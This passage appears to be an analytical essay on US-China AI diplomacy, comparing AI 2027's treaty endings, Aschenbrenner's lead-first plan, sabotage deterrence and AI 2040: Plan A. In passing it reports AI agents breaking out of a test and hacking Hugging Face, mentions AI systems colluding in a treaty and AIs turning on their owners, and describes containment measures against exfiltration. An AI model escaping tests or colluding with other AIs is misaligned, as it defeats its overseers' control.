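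Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers the race ending the only realistic one. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), which gives his own views and not the institute's, he writes that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously. He thinks leaders used to managing people would ask for better oversight of an AI, not a fundamentally different kind of mind. If one country stopped and returned to safer systems, he expects the other would overtake it. If both paused, he thinks enthusiasts would take the technology to a third country, so only a global moratorium would be likely to work. He also expects both governments to cheat by continuing their research in secret.

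Some of these objections apply less to the treaty in the story than to a pause that humans might negotiate. OpenBrain does go back to a safer system, and it recovers because it has five times as much compute as DeepCent. Consensus-1 is also supposed to find secret research. Harms's doubt about the leaders is harder to answer. In the race ending, the General Secretary makes his biggest offer partly because safety researchers have frightened him. If Harms is right about how leaders think, the General Secretary would lack that motive, though he would still fear American power.

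Harms finds a treaty between AI systems easier to believe. In the race ending, he thinks AI systems could help produce one in 2028, a year earlier than in the story, and that superintelligences could probably design a successor that divided resources fairly. Gatlen, who responded to the scenario on an online forum, finds the cooperation between Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI implausible because one is so much more powerful than the other and because they would have difficulty negotiating.

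In the slowdown ending, the stronger AI takes the larger share, so unequal power does not prevent a deal. Gatlen's objection is more serious for the race ending, where DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman in early 2028 and Agent-5 is far beyond the best humans in every field by the middle of the year. Agent-5 could perhaps wait a little longer and take everything. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly answer this by explaining that Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed, because it would lose almost nothing from a short delay and could lose everything in a failed gamble. Such an AI might well accept less than everything to avoid a war. It is unclear whether it would give up half, and AI 2027 does not specify the shares in the 2029 deal.

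Harms and Gatlen also doubted that one American company would be well ahead of the others, and later evidence supports them. *AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's American competitors three to nine months behind, but AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated the gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. The gap matters for the treaty because China's fear in December 2027 comes from the merger of the American projects. That merger depends on the heads of five companies accepting a junior position, and executives who were a few weeks behind might be less willing to do that than executives who had already lost.

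### How far the dates have slipped

The same assessment, from February 2026, compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. On quantitative measures, AI progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The group calculated the 65% by averaging over categories, because almost half of its 15 separate predictions were about compute. A simple average over all 15 would have given 75%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

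However, AI had accelerated AI research less than predicted. The newsletter Second Thoughts argues that this acceleration is the most important component of the forecast. It is surely the most important for the treaties, since China's offers in the story come from its fear that the acceleration will leave it behind. In reply to a similar comment on its blog, the AI Futures Project said that the low score was arguably too harsh. The group wrote *AI 2027* before the research organisation METR published its experiment in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them, so it started from too high an estimate for early 2025. It believes that the acceleration increased during the year, but admits that nobody can measure this well.

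In the story, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027. The AI Futures Project calculated that at 65% of that pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and in the number of researchers, the group moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Its members have since moved their personal forecasts earlier. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In its delayed second-quarter update, the group reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter again.

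If diplomacy also moved at 65% of the scenario's pace, counting from its publication in April 2025, China's offer of November 2027 would shift to the spring of 2029 and the treaty of July 2028 to the spring of 2030. Alternatively, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is about 15 months later than the similar milestone in the story, and the same delay would put the offer in early 2029 and the treaty that autumn. These dates are rough, because governments need not keep pace with AI research. But both calculations put the offer and the treaty after January 2029, when the current American president's term ends. The treaty could not then help a vice president win the 2028 election, and the winner of that election would have to answer the Chinese offer.

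## Why does Situational Awareness want an American lead before any deal?

In both endings of *AI 2027*, an American president turns down a deal with China because his country is ahead. Ten months before that scenario appeared, Aschenbrenner (2024) argued in *Situational Awareness* that the United States and its allies should get so far ahead that China cannot hope to win, and then offer it terms. Most of the argument is in two chapters, "The Free World Must Prevail" and "The Project". It is partly advocacy and partly a prediction of what Washington will do once it understands the technology. Lawfare pointed out that Aschenbrenner had money at stake, since he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

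### From military advantage to a deal

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition barely matched Iraq in troops and tanks, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it destroyed more than 3,000 tanks while losing 31. A much shorter lead in superintelligence could have the same effect, he argues, because billions of automated scientists and engineers would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He expects such a lead to be decisive even against a nuclear power. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage the nuclear weapons, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

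Situational Awareness calls the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". It argues that a government that took AI seriously enough to worry about its dangers would also realise that falling a few months behind could be permanent. Breaking the treaty to race ahead would be too tempting, and each side would expect the other to try it. The paper contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, when the superpowers made large cuts but still had thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If both had gone down to zero, or if the technology had been changing every month, one side could have cheated with a crash programme and overwhelmed the other.

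Situational Awareness therefore argues that an alliance of democracies should get well ahead before anyone negotiates. Its model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. The new alliance would include Britain, for Google DeepMind; Japan and South Korea, for their place in the chip supply chain; and other allies, for their industry. The leading American AI companies would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a project directed by the government.

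Aschenbrenner thinks an American lead is not guaranteed. By his estimate, China pays only two to three times as much as America for the same AI computing performance. China has also built about as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He thinks better algorithms could give America an advantage equivalent to a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger, but only if China does not steal them. In 2024 he considered security at American AI companies so poor that stealing the algorithms would be trivial.

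In *IV. The Project*, *Situational Awareness* forecasts that the government project will be under way at some point between late 2026 and 2028, with an intelligence explosion by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence by 2030. It gives no date for the offer to China, which comes when it is clear that America will "decisively win". On this timetable, that would presumably be towards the end of the decade.

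### What the lead buys

The lead is also supposed to make AI safer. Aschenbrenner thinks the developers of superintelligence may need to pause for six months during the intelligence explosion, or divert much of their compute to safety research, to make sure they can control their systems. They can do this only if nobody is about to overtake them. He says a two-year lead would leave room for such decisions, while a two-month lead would not.

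He expects automated researchers to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year, improving efficiency by a factor of 100,000 or more. At a steady pace, that is a factor of about 300 every six months. Suppose America stops for six months while China continues at this speed. If America started two months ahead, it ends up four months behind, with algorithms about 46 times less efficient than China's. If it started two years ahead, it is still 18 months ahead, and China may not have begun its own intelligence explosion.

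A national lead does not help if several American companies are competing, because any company that stopped would fall behind the rest. This is one reason Aschenbrenner favors a merged project. He is not confident that the government would run the project well, but he trusts the government more than a startup.

Each month that America spends on safety takes a month off the lead that is supposed to get China to negotiate, a problem Aschenbrenner does not discuss much. A two-year lead can cover one long pause and perhaps two, but two critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, think the actual lead is probably only a few months. On that estimate, America's lead is far shorter than Aschenbrenner's plan requires.

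### What China is offered

In the bargain, America would guarantee noninterference in China's affairs and give China a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. Aschenbrenner describes a similar offer to a broader group of countries, including non-democracies, and specifies there that America would commit not to use superintelligence offensively against them.

In return, these countries would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments about the AI systems they deploy, and accept restrictions on applications with both civilian and military uses. The offer is modelled on President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Neither chapter explains how China could check that America was keeping its promise, or what China could do if America broke it.

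Aschenbrenner expects China to accept the offer because it will know it has lost. He also wants the offer to prevent a last-ditch Chinese military attack on Western AI projects, so he recognizes the main difficulty, which is that China might attack instead of accepting.

### Why would the losing side wait?

If a lead in superintelligence means permanent dominance, China has a strong reason to act before America's lead becomes decisive. Aschenbrenner admits in a footnote that there will be "a big incentive" to disable enemy computing clusters before then. Taiwan adds to the danger because the world's chip supply depends on it. He compares the situation to having most of the world's uranium in Berlin in 1960.

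Whether China waits for a deal depends on how much it trusts America to honour it and how likely an attack is to succeed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China values the existing balance of power at 10, an honoured deal at 6 and subjugation at 0. Attacking American data centres lowers China's payoff by 2 whatever the outcome. Success restores the balance, while failure leads America to withdraw the deal, leaving China subjugated. With a 50% chance of success, attacking is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. Waiting is worth 6*q*, where *q* is the probability that America honours the deal, so China should wait only if *q* is above one half. Later, when America has protected its data centres and an attack has only a 25% chance of success, attacking is worth 0.5, and China should wait if *q* is above one twelfth.

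In Aschenbrenner's plan, America makes its offer late, when China has so few alternatives that it hardly needs to believe the promise to accept. The dangerous period is earlier, when an attack might still work and America has not yet offered anything.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, base their theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on the assumption that the losing side would not wait. Under the theory, if one country makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to missile strikes on data centres if necessary. Because each government knows this, none makes the attempt.

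Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not make Russia, for example, feel safe. They say sabotage is feasible because data centres are huge and hot, which makes them hard to put underground, and because the chip supply chain is fragile. The clearest red line would be fully autonomous AI research. Governments would discuss such limits in advance, respond to violations in gradual steps, and eventually add inspections.

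Hendrycks and Khoja's view is almost the opposite of Aschenbrenner's. They think other countries could treat the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence as an act of war, so trying to gain a decisive lead could provoke an attack. They also advise against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation, whereas Aschenbrenner wants to lock the laboratories down as soon as possible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over racing, argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a ballistic missile attack. Good security might therefore keep Chinese spies out but leave the Chinese government with no way to stop an American project except missiles.

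*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions two precedents for sabotage, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War. It also points out that a stable standoff would require each side to be able to see and disrupt what the other is doing.

Critics doubt both conditions. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither America nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war, and fears that both governments would watch each other so nervously that a mistake could cause one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence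 is harder to observe than the theory assumes.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney criticize MAIM, questioning whether victims could reliably identify an attacker and retaliate, as they could after a nuclear strike. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by prevention and needs no retaliation, so a government can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks AI could go from automated research to superintelligence in days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this would take months or years according to most projections, and that inspections would make earlier red lines possible.

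Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise the harder problem that the threat of sabotage gives a country little reason to stop its project, because it loses the project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still force a determined rival to spend resources on protection, slow it down and make its intentions obvious. That may be true, but it is a much weaker claim than saying the threat would deter every country from trying.

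Their most general reply is that the critics' complaint is with the race to superintelligence, which would tempt governments to attack whether or not anyone had a theory about it. I find this persuasive for Aschenbrenner's plan. America would be in danger if Chinese leaders thought that an attack might work and that doing nothing would be worse, even if China had no reliable way to stop America.

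Mazarr proposes making an attack less attractive. America and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and America would disperse and protect its own while keeping up with the technology. He compares this to the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first without facing retaliation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts avoiding disaster ahead of winning. Both proposals rely on resilience, which Hendrycks and Khoja fear could look like preparation for a breakout. Whether protection reassures a rival probably depends on whether the protected country is trying to pull ahead.

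### How decisive would the advantage be?

Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with discoveries taking years to turn into usable weapons or products. If so, it may never become clear to everyone that America has won, which would leave no obvious time to make the offer Aschenbrenner proposes.

James Fearon, a political scientist, disputes the military premise. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that even a vastly superior AI is unlikely to free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Its rivals could disconnect their command systems from outside networks, and if its missile defences became excellent, they could smuggle small nuclear devices into its cities as traffickers smuggle drugs. A first strike would also be a single, enormously complicated operation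 that nobody could test beforehand. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

If Fearon is right, China could survive losing the AI race and refuse the American terms. It would also have less reason to attack in desperation. A treaty between near-equals would be easier too, because a few months of cheating would no longer be decisive. Aschenbrenner claims that an early treaty would fail and that a late offer would succeed. Both claims depend on the leader's advantage being overwhelming, so doubt about its size weakens both.

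However, Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that leaders who feared a disarming strike could launch a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

### The offer of 1946

The dangerous period would be shorter if America made its offer earlier. America tried this once with nuclear weapons. In June 1946, when no other country had the bomb, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mines, and inspect the rest. Permanent members of the Security Council could not veto punishment for countries that broke the rules. Once the system was working, America would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones.

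Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and set up controls afterwards. The Soviets also refused to give up the veto. Under the American plan, they would have had to open their country to inspectors and stop their own bomb programme while America still had its weapons, with no guarantee that America would complete its part. The talks got nowhere, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

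Aschenbrenner's offer has the same sequencing problem as the Baruch Plan. It is less generous, because Baruch promised that America would eventually give up its bombs, while Aschenbrenner would have America keep superintelligence. Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project also supports Aschenbrenner's emphasis on security, because stolen designs helped end the American nuclear monopoly much sooner than many Americans expected.

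The comparison fails because the balance of power would be different. In mid-1946 America had only about nine bombs, the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe, and Stalin could reasonably expect to catch up, so it made sense for him to refuse. Aschenbrenner would wait until China could not expect to catch up. China would then lack Stalin's reason for refusing, but it would also lack his peaceful alternative, which was to build his own bomb. It would have to accept the terms or attack.

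Aschenbrenner calls American leadership followed by nonproliferation the only path "that's been shown to work". That approach worked on countries without nuclear weapons, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 19 years after the first Soviet test, and the Soviet Union helped draft it as a nuclear power. The precedent therefore supports his offer to smaller countries better than his offer to China.

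### Can a winner make a believable promise?

A country about to become dominant has a commitment problem. It may sincerely promise to leave its rival alone, but once it has won, the rival can no longer punish it for breaking the promise. Aschenbrenner himself gives a strong reason to doubt such promises when he writes that it will be hard for anyone to resist the "terrible temptation" to use superintelligence to crush opposition. He is mainly thinking of dictators and trusts American institutions to do better. Chinese leaders would have to share that trust to believe an American promise, even though the essay says freedom cannot survive if they win.

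The Quebec Agreement, Aschenbrenner's model for the alliance, is a discouraging precedent. The United States had promised Britain nuclear cooperation, including after the war. It broke that promise to a close ally within a year of victory, when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946 and cut Britain off. Most members didn't know the promises existed. Aschenbrenner wants Congress to be informed this time, and a public treaty approved by the Senate would be harder to discard than a secret pact, though it would still depend on later presidents.

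The best defence of the plan in Situational Awareness is that America would find its promise easy to keep. If superintelligence made the economy grow by tens of percent a year, America could share a great deal with little sacrifice. America would also have good reason to want China's cooperation, because a desperate nuclear power is dangerous and somebody has to stop terrorists and smaller states from building new weapons. Allies with a real say in the project could object if America went back on the deal. America also had a nuclear monopoly for four years and did not use it to destroy the Soviet Union, although it had so few bombs in the early years that it may not have been able to.

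If Aschenbrenner is right that near-equals would cheat, an early treaty could leave the more honest country behind, which is worse for it than having no treaty. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, the AI Futures Project judges a race between governments to be far worse than a deal and objects that it is unclear how they would get out of it. Aschenbrenner's answer is that one side wins and then makes peace, but this requires the winner to want a deal when it needs one least.

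While the contest was still open, America could make its offer more credible by giving China something hard to take back, such as computing capacity on Chinese soil or inspectors inside the American project. Doing so would shrink the American lead and require some of the trust and monitoring whose absence, Aschenbrenner thinks, makes an early treaty impossible.

### The lead-first view in American policy

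American policy documents have taken up the idea of a lead more readily than the idea of offering China a deal. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, recommends exporting American AI to allies, enforcing chip controls more strictly and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. In November 2025 another order launched the Genesis Mission and compared it to the Manhattan Project, but the mission is meant to use AI in scientific research and does not merge the AI companies. None of these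 documents proposes terms for China once America has won. The government has also protected the lead less strictly than Aschenbrenner would like. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

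## What agreement does AI 2040: Plan A propose, and why would both sides sign it?

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, America offers China a deal in 2029, when it is ahead in the AI race but has not won, and the terms let China catch up. Aschenbrenner would have America offer terms only after winning. The AI Futures Project wrote both *Plan A* and *AI 2027*, where an American president turns down a deal in each ending. *Plan A* is a recommendation rather than a prediction like *AI 2027*, so its president makes a deal because the AI Futures Project thinks a president should. The project calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for" but does not claim that a president will make such a deal.

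### From the 2028 election to 2040

Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that almost nothing important happens in the story before the deal. Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, along with other small reforms, but the companies keep racing. By 2028 AI has become the main issue in the presidential election. AI 2040: Plan A leaves open who wins, but the winner carries out the AI policy they campaigned on.

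In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander explains what changes the government's mind. After several scares like the one over Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026, officials conclude that they have no control over events as long as the race continues. Their analysts also insist that China would gain a dangerous advantage if America slowed down alone. The president therefore proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly, and China agrees. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, which is Larsen's median forecast. (Thomas Larsen is the scenario's lead author. Kokotajlo expects it sooner.)

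AI progress under the slowdown is still fast, though slower than in an intelligence explosion. By about 2035, AI systems match the best human professionals in nearly every field, and the economy doubles about once a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans still have jobs. A "citizen's dividend" supports the rest, rising from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Around 2040, the governments hand some of their powers to AI systems they have come to trust, and superintelligence follows soon after.

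### The terms

In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo summarizes the deal in four principles: buy time, publish all AI research, let other companies and countries catch up, and make the progress reversible.

To buy time, the two countries ban intelligence explosions and set a ceiling on AI capabilities. In the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training better systems, but only in data centres that both governments can inspect. The governments raise the ceiling together, at the same rate, and stop in the mid-2030s at the level of the best human experts. Alexander explains that they stop there because people could probably still contain such systems even if the systems had bad goals, but could not contain a superintelligence. Guards would search visitors for USB drives, AI systems from rival companies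 would watch for suspicious behaviour, and the data centres' connections would be so slow that copying a system out would take decades.

Under the agreement, each country regulates its own companies, with no global regulator, and governments argue about the hard cases. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI acquire new skills after its developers have finished testing it. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban. The President calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if America adopts one too. In general, countries ban a practice everywhere when most of them consider it unsafe, though the views of more powerful countries count for more.

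In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic quotes this episode and objects that the plan is only half a deal, because it describes in detail how each government sees what the other is doing but includes almost nothing on how they settle disagreements about it. The critic argues that governments usually sign agreements to limit the room for threats, as with dispute settlement at the World Trade Organization. The AI Futures Project replied that it would happily adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one, and that bargaining in the open would still improve on the present. That is a fair reply, but the gap may be hard to fill. With only two main parties, a formal procedure needs someone to break ties, and the critic doubts that Washington and Beijing would agree on who that should be.

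The second principle, publishing the research, is the most radical of the four. A member of METR's staff explains it in *total research transparency would be nice*, published on Planned Obsolescence. Roughly, anyone in the world could see whatever a company's own researchers can see, including training code and designs, and run the same experiments. The exceptions are the weights, customers' data, a few other sensitive things, and data centres that only answer customers' questions, all of which would stay private. Kokotajlo thinks engineers could make these data centres almost useless for training by limiting the bandwidth between their chips.

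Other companies and countries then catch up because they can read how the leaders did it. Kokotajlo wants this to happen for its own sake. He told Lawfare that even if America had several leading AI companies, its government could nationalise them all and leave one man in charge of all the AI. Smaller countries join as observers, with something short of a vote. In return for following the rules, they get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the new wealth.

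The governments also have to limit economic growth, since it could start another arms race. If two economies began at the same size and one grew by 150% a year and the other by 100%, the first would be about nine times the size of the second after ten years. In the story, countries agree that their economies will at most double each year, and they confine AI-driven industry to zones that everyone monitors.

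The last principle deals with a danger that the deal itself creates. The world keeps building data centres while the agreement lasts, so if it collapses, the race resumes with much more compute. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this could leave the world worse off than if there had been no deal, particularly if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much compute makes research three times faster. On that estimate, a hundredfold increase would make it about ten times faster. *Plan A* would let each side destroy the other's new data centres if the deal breaks down. The data centres could have built-in kill switches, or the American ones could be put in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. That would remove the extra chips, but not the better algorithms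 that everyone had published in the meantime.

Progress resumes in two steps. First, when the governments are very certain that their AI systems are aligned, they give those systems the final say over a few dangerous powers. For instance, an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup, while human leaders kept making ordinary policy. The second step, building superintelligence, requires stronger proof, in the form of an alignment method that would demonstrably work on it. Both steps happen in 2040 in the story, but Alexander says that date is mainly for the sake of the narrative and that people should wait until 2100 if necessary. According to the interview, the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody solves alignment.

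### What each side gets

China's leaders in the scenario share some of America's motives. They see AI moving too fast, disrupting society and perhaps threatening human survival. By 2029 China is also significantly behind America in AI and compute, each of which helps the other grow, so it would gain from a deal that enforces a tie. It would also get to read American research, gain time for its companies to catch up and acquire the ability to wreck American data centres. In return, it would have to open its AI research to foreigners and its data centres to American inspectors.

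America gives up much more than China. According to Planned Obsolescence, the deal would wipe out most of the companies' enormously valuable intellectual property and surrender "a huge chunk" of the country's lead. In further extracts from the interview in Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compares the deal to nuclear nonproliferation, where leading powers also accepted some restraint. He thinks the case for restraint is stronger with AI. Advanced AI could turn on its owners, which he considers more likely than not under present conditions, and it could help a president end American democracy, whereas a country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to go off by themselves and are of little use to a president against domestic opponents. Many Americans would therefore have reasons to want limits on their own side's AI as well as China's.

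He finds another precedent in the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union went quickly from hostility to constant military coordination, even as Soviet spies were stealing atomic bomb secrets. He imagines *Plan A* working the same way, with hundreds of officials on each side in daily contact, rather than as a treaty that leaders sign before going home. The comparison shows that rivals can cooperate closely without trust. But the Soviet Union had already been invaded when the alliance began, and it broke up soon after the enemy surrendered. *Plan A* has to last about 11 years against a danger that many people in both countries may still doubt.

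### The bargaining problem

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that a deal requires more than a shared fear, and that the two countries must also agree on who keeps the lead, who sees the research and who sets the limits. Washington would refuse the access and the time to catch up that would attract Beijing. If the deal protected America's lead instead, Beijing would see it as containment. Better inspections cannot help, Friedman argues, if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable.

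Whether there is a division both sides would accept depends heavily on how dangerous their leaders think a race would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the future benefits of AI are worth 100, that the winner of a race takes everything, and that America would win 80% of the time. Suppose also that both governments see a 50% chance that a race ends in a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing, and a 15% chance of such a catastrophe under a deal. (The 15% is Kokotajlo's estimate for *Plan A*.) Racing is then worth 40 to America and 10 to China, while an even split under a deal is worth 42.5 to each, so both should sign.

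Suppose they put the danger at 10% in a race and 2% under a deal. Racing is then worth 72 to America and an even split only 49, so America would refuse an even split and want at least 73% of the benefits. China could still accept that, because racing is worth only 18 to it. But if Chinese leaders believed they had a 40% chance of winning, they would want at least 37%, and the two demands would together exceed 100%. With the higher estimates of danger, the same Chinese optimism would not prevent a deal.

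So Friedman's objection is right about leaders who think the risk is small, but much weaker against leaders who share Kokotajlo's fears. Its force therefore depends on whether leaders will come to share them. Friedman complains that AI 2040: Plan A treats this as a matter of information. As he reports it, the plan's FAQ suggests that the Chinese Communist Party has not yet understood how much is at stake but will do so once the evidence is clear. He replies that Chinese leaders might understand the argument perfectly well and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI in a system that exposes their research and limits the Party's discretion.

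China's leaders might also think they are doing fine. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. A confident rising power might not accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid a defeat it may not expect. The AI Futures Project conceded that such confidence would seriously weaken China's reason to sign, but added that America would have more reason to want a deal if China were catching up. The side that is behind should generally be keener, so news about who is ahead tends to make one government more willing to sign and the other less, while a deal needs both to be willing at once.

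The explanation of why America would sign has the same weakness, because *AI 2040: Plan A* assumes a president who sees the danger. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds the scenario implausible because he does not believe superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent. thezvi disagrees with Lee but accepts that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming soon should oppose the plan. He answers the objections that America or China would never do it with "Not with that attitude" and tells the objectors to look for an alternative. His reply gives a reason to try but no evidence that trying would succeed.

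Friedman points out that even a frightened president would need Congress for money and the Senate's consent for a formal treaty, and that courts would hear the companies' claims. He thinks Plan A gives each country the other's strengths, so that America suddenly directs industry as China does, while China becomes as open to audit as America. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would want something in return for their part in the chip supply chain. Kyle Corbitt, whom thezvi quotes, cannot imagine Canadians letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, especially when Canada was chosen because America could easily seize the data centres there. thezvi thinks the money would solve this. It might for a few sites, but Canadian voters would be agreeing to become the place where a conflict between two nuclear powers starts.

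Friedman would begin with much smaller agreements, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for particular catastrophic abilities, human control over nuclear launches, and some relief from export controls in return for compliance. He treats *Plan A* as a possible distant endpoint.

Friedman reports that the authors individually gave the plan a 3–15% chance of happening, and the range in the July interview was 5–20% for the plan or something like it. Kokotajlo raised his own estimate from 15% to 18% after OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test that month and hacked the company Hugging Face. He was also encouraged when 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition for governments to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate this internationally, and OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed it. He still thinks the plan will probably not happen, but he told Axios that it is worth recommending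 what would be good even to people who will probably not listen.

### Openness and concentrated power

Publishing the research is how the deal would be enforced and much of what China would get in return, so Plan A could not easily drop it to please Washington. Planned Obsolescence gives a practical argument for publication, based on METR's work on a report about the risk that companies lose control of their AI. METR could only send the companies questions with an obvious link to that risk, and lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers. Planned Obsolescence repeats a friend's comparison of this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors. With open research, outsiders could look for problems they had not thought to ask about, and a rival company's engineers could point out when somebody broke the spirit of a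 rule.

Openness can harm safety as well as profits. In the continual learning episode, AI 2040: Plan A warns that the published results would be "a huge gift" to any secret project. Planned Obsolescence predicts that governments will probably have to settle for outside auditors with more limited access. Those auditors could keep a discovery like continual learning from spreading, but China would learn much less from American companies and would have less reason to sign.

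*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also warns that governments could misuse so much access. In the scenario, nearly all business and politics passes through AI systems in monitored data centres. Companies could promise not to record customers' conversations only on computing equal to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips worldwide, while up to 100 billion chips' worth would carry no such promise. Countries would also ban new advanced open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines. The privacy rules have no protection comparable to the elaborate threats that keep the two governments from leaving the deal.

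The AI Futures Project answered that surveillance would be worse without a deal, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would see less of what they did with it. It also said the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models. Another commenter objected that for any plan that spreads power, there is a similar plan in which those who carry it out keep the power for themselves, and they would always prefer that one. The group replied that several governments sharing control, some of them democracies, would be far better than a single dictator. That reply is reasonable if the alternative is a race that one company or country wins. It is less reassuring for people in countries with no real vote, who would depend on Washington and Beijing disagreeing with each other.

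### The other plans

In the scenario's 2028 campaign, the candidates argue over five options. Plan D, the default, is to race as fast as possible. Under Plan C, America uses a few months of its lead to work on safety. Under Plan B, it also tries to slow China down by force, with measures ranging from very strict export controls to cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres. Plan S is to shut down AI development and, like *Plan A*, requires a deal with China. After the Hugging Face incident, Kokotajlo cut his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%.

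*AI 2040: Plan A* is sympathetic to Plan S but expects it to be hard to sell and unstable. Alexander gives several reasons for not going too slowly. Arms control agreements tend to break down, as New START did after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. China might hide about 1.5% of its chips, and the paper's authors calculate that a secret project using them could reach superintelligence in somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms will also keep improving, until someone could train a dangerous AI on hardware small enough to hide anywhere. Friedman reports the authors' estimate that Plan A has a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, which is roughly the time it needs.

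Nate Soares of MIRI, whom thezvi also quotes, doubts that *Plan A* would work as written, but for a different reason. He thinks researchers working with AI on alignment would probably settle on a wrong answer and go ahead anyway. He has more hope for Plan S, which he thinks has a chance. If humanity were especially competent and lucky, *Plan A* might produce evidence that persuaded world leaders to switch to Plan S, so he writes that attempting *Plan A* "doesn't look completely fatal".

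### Starting at home

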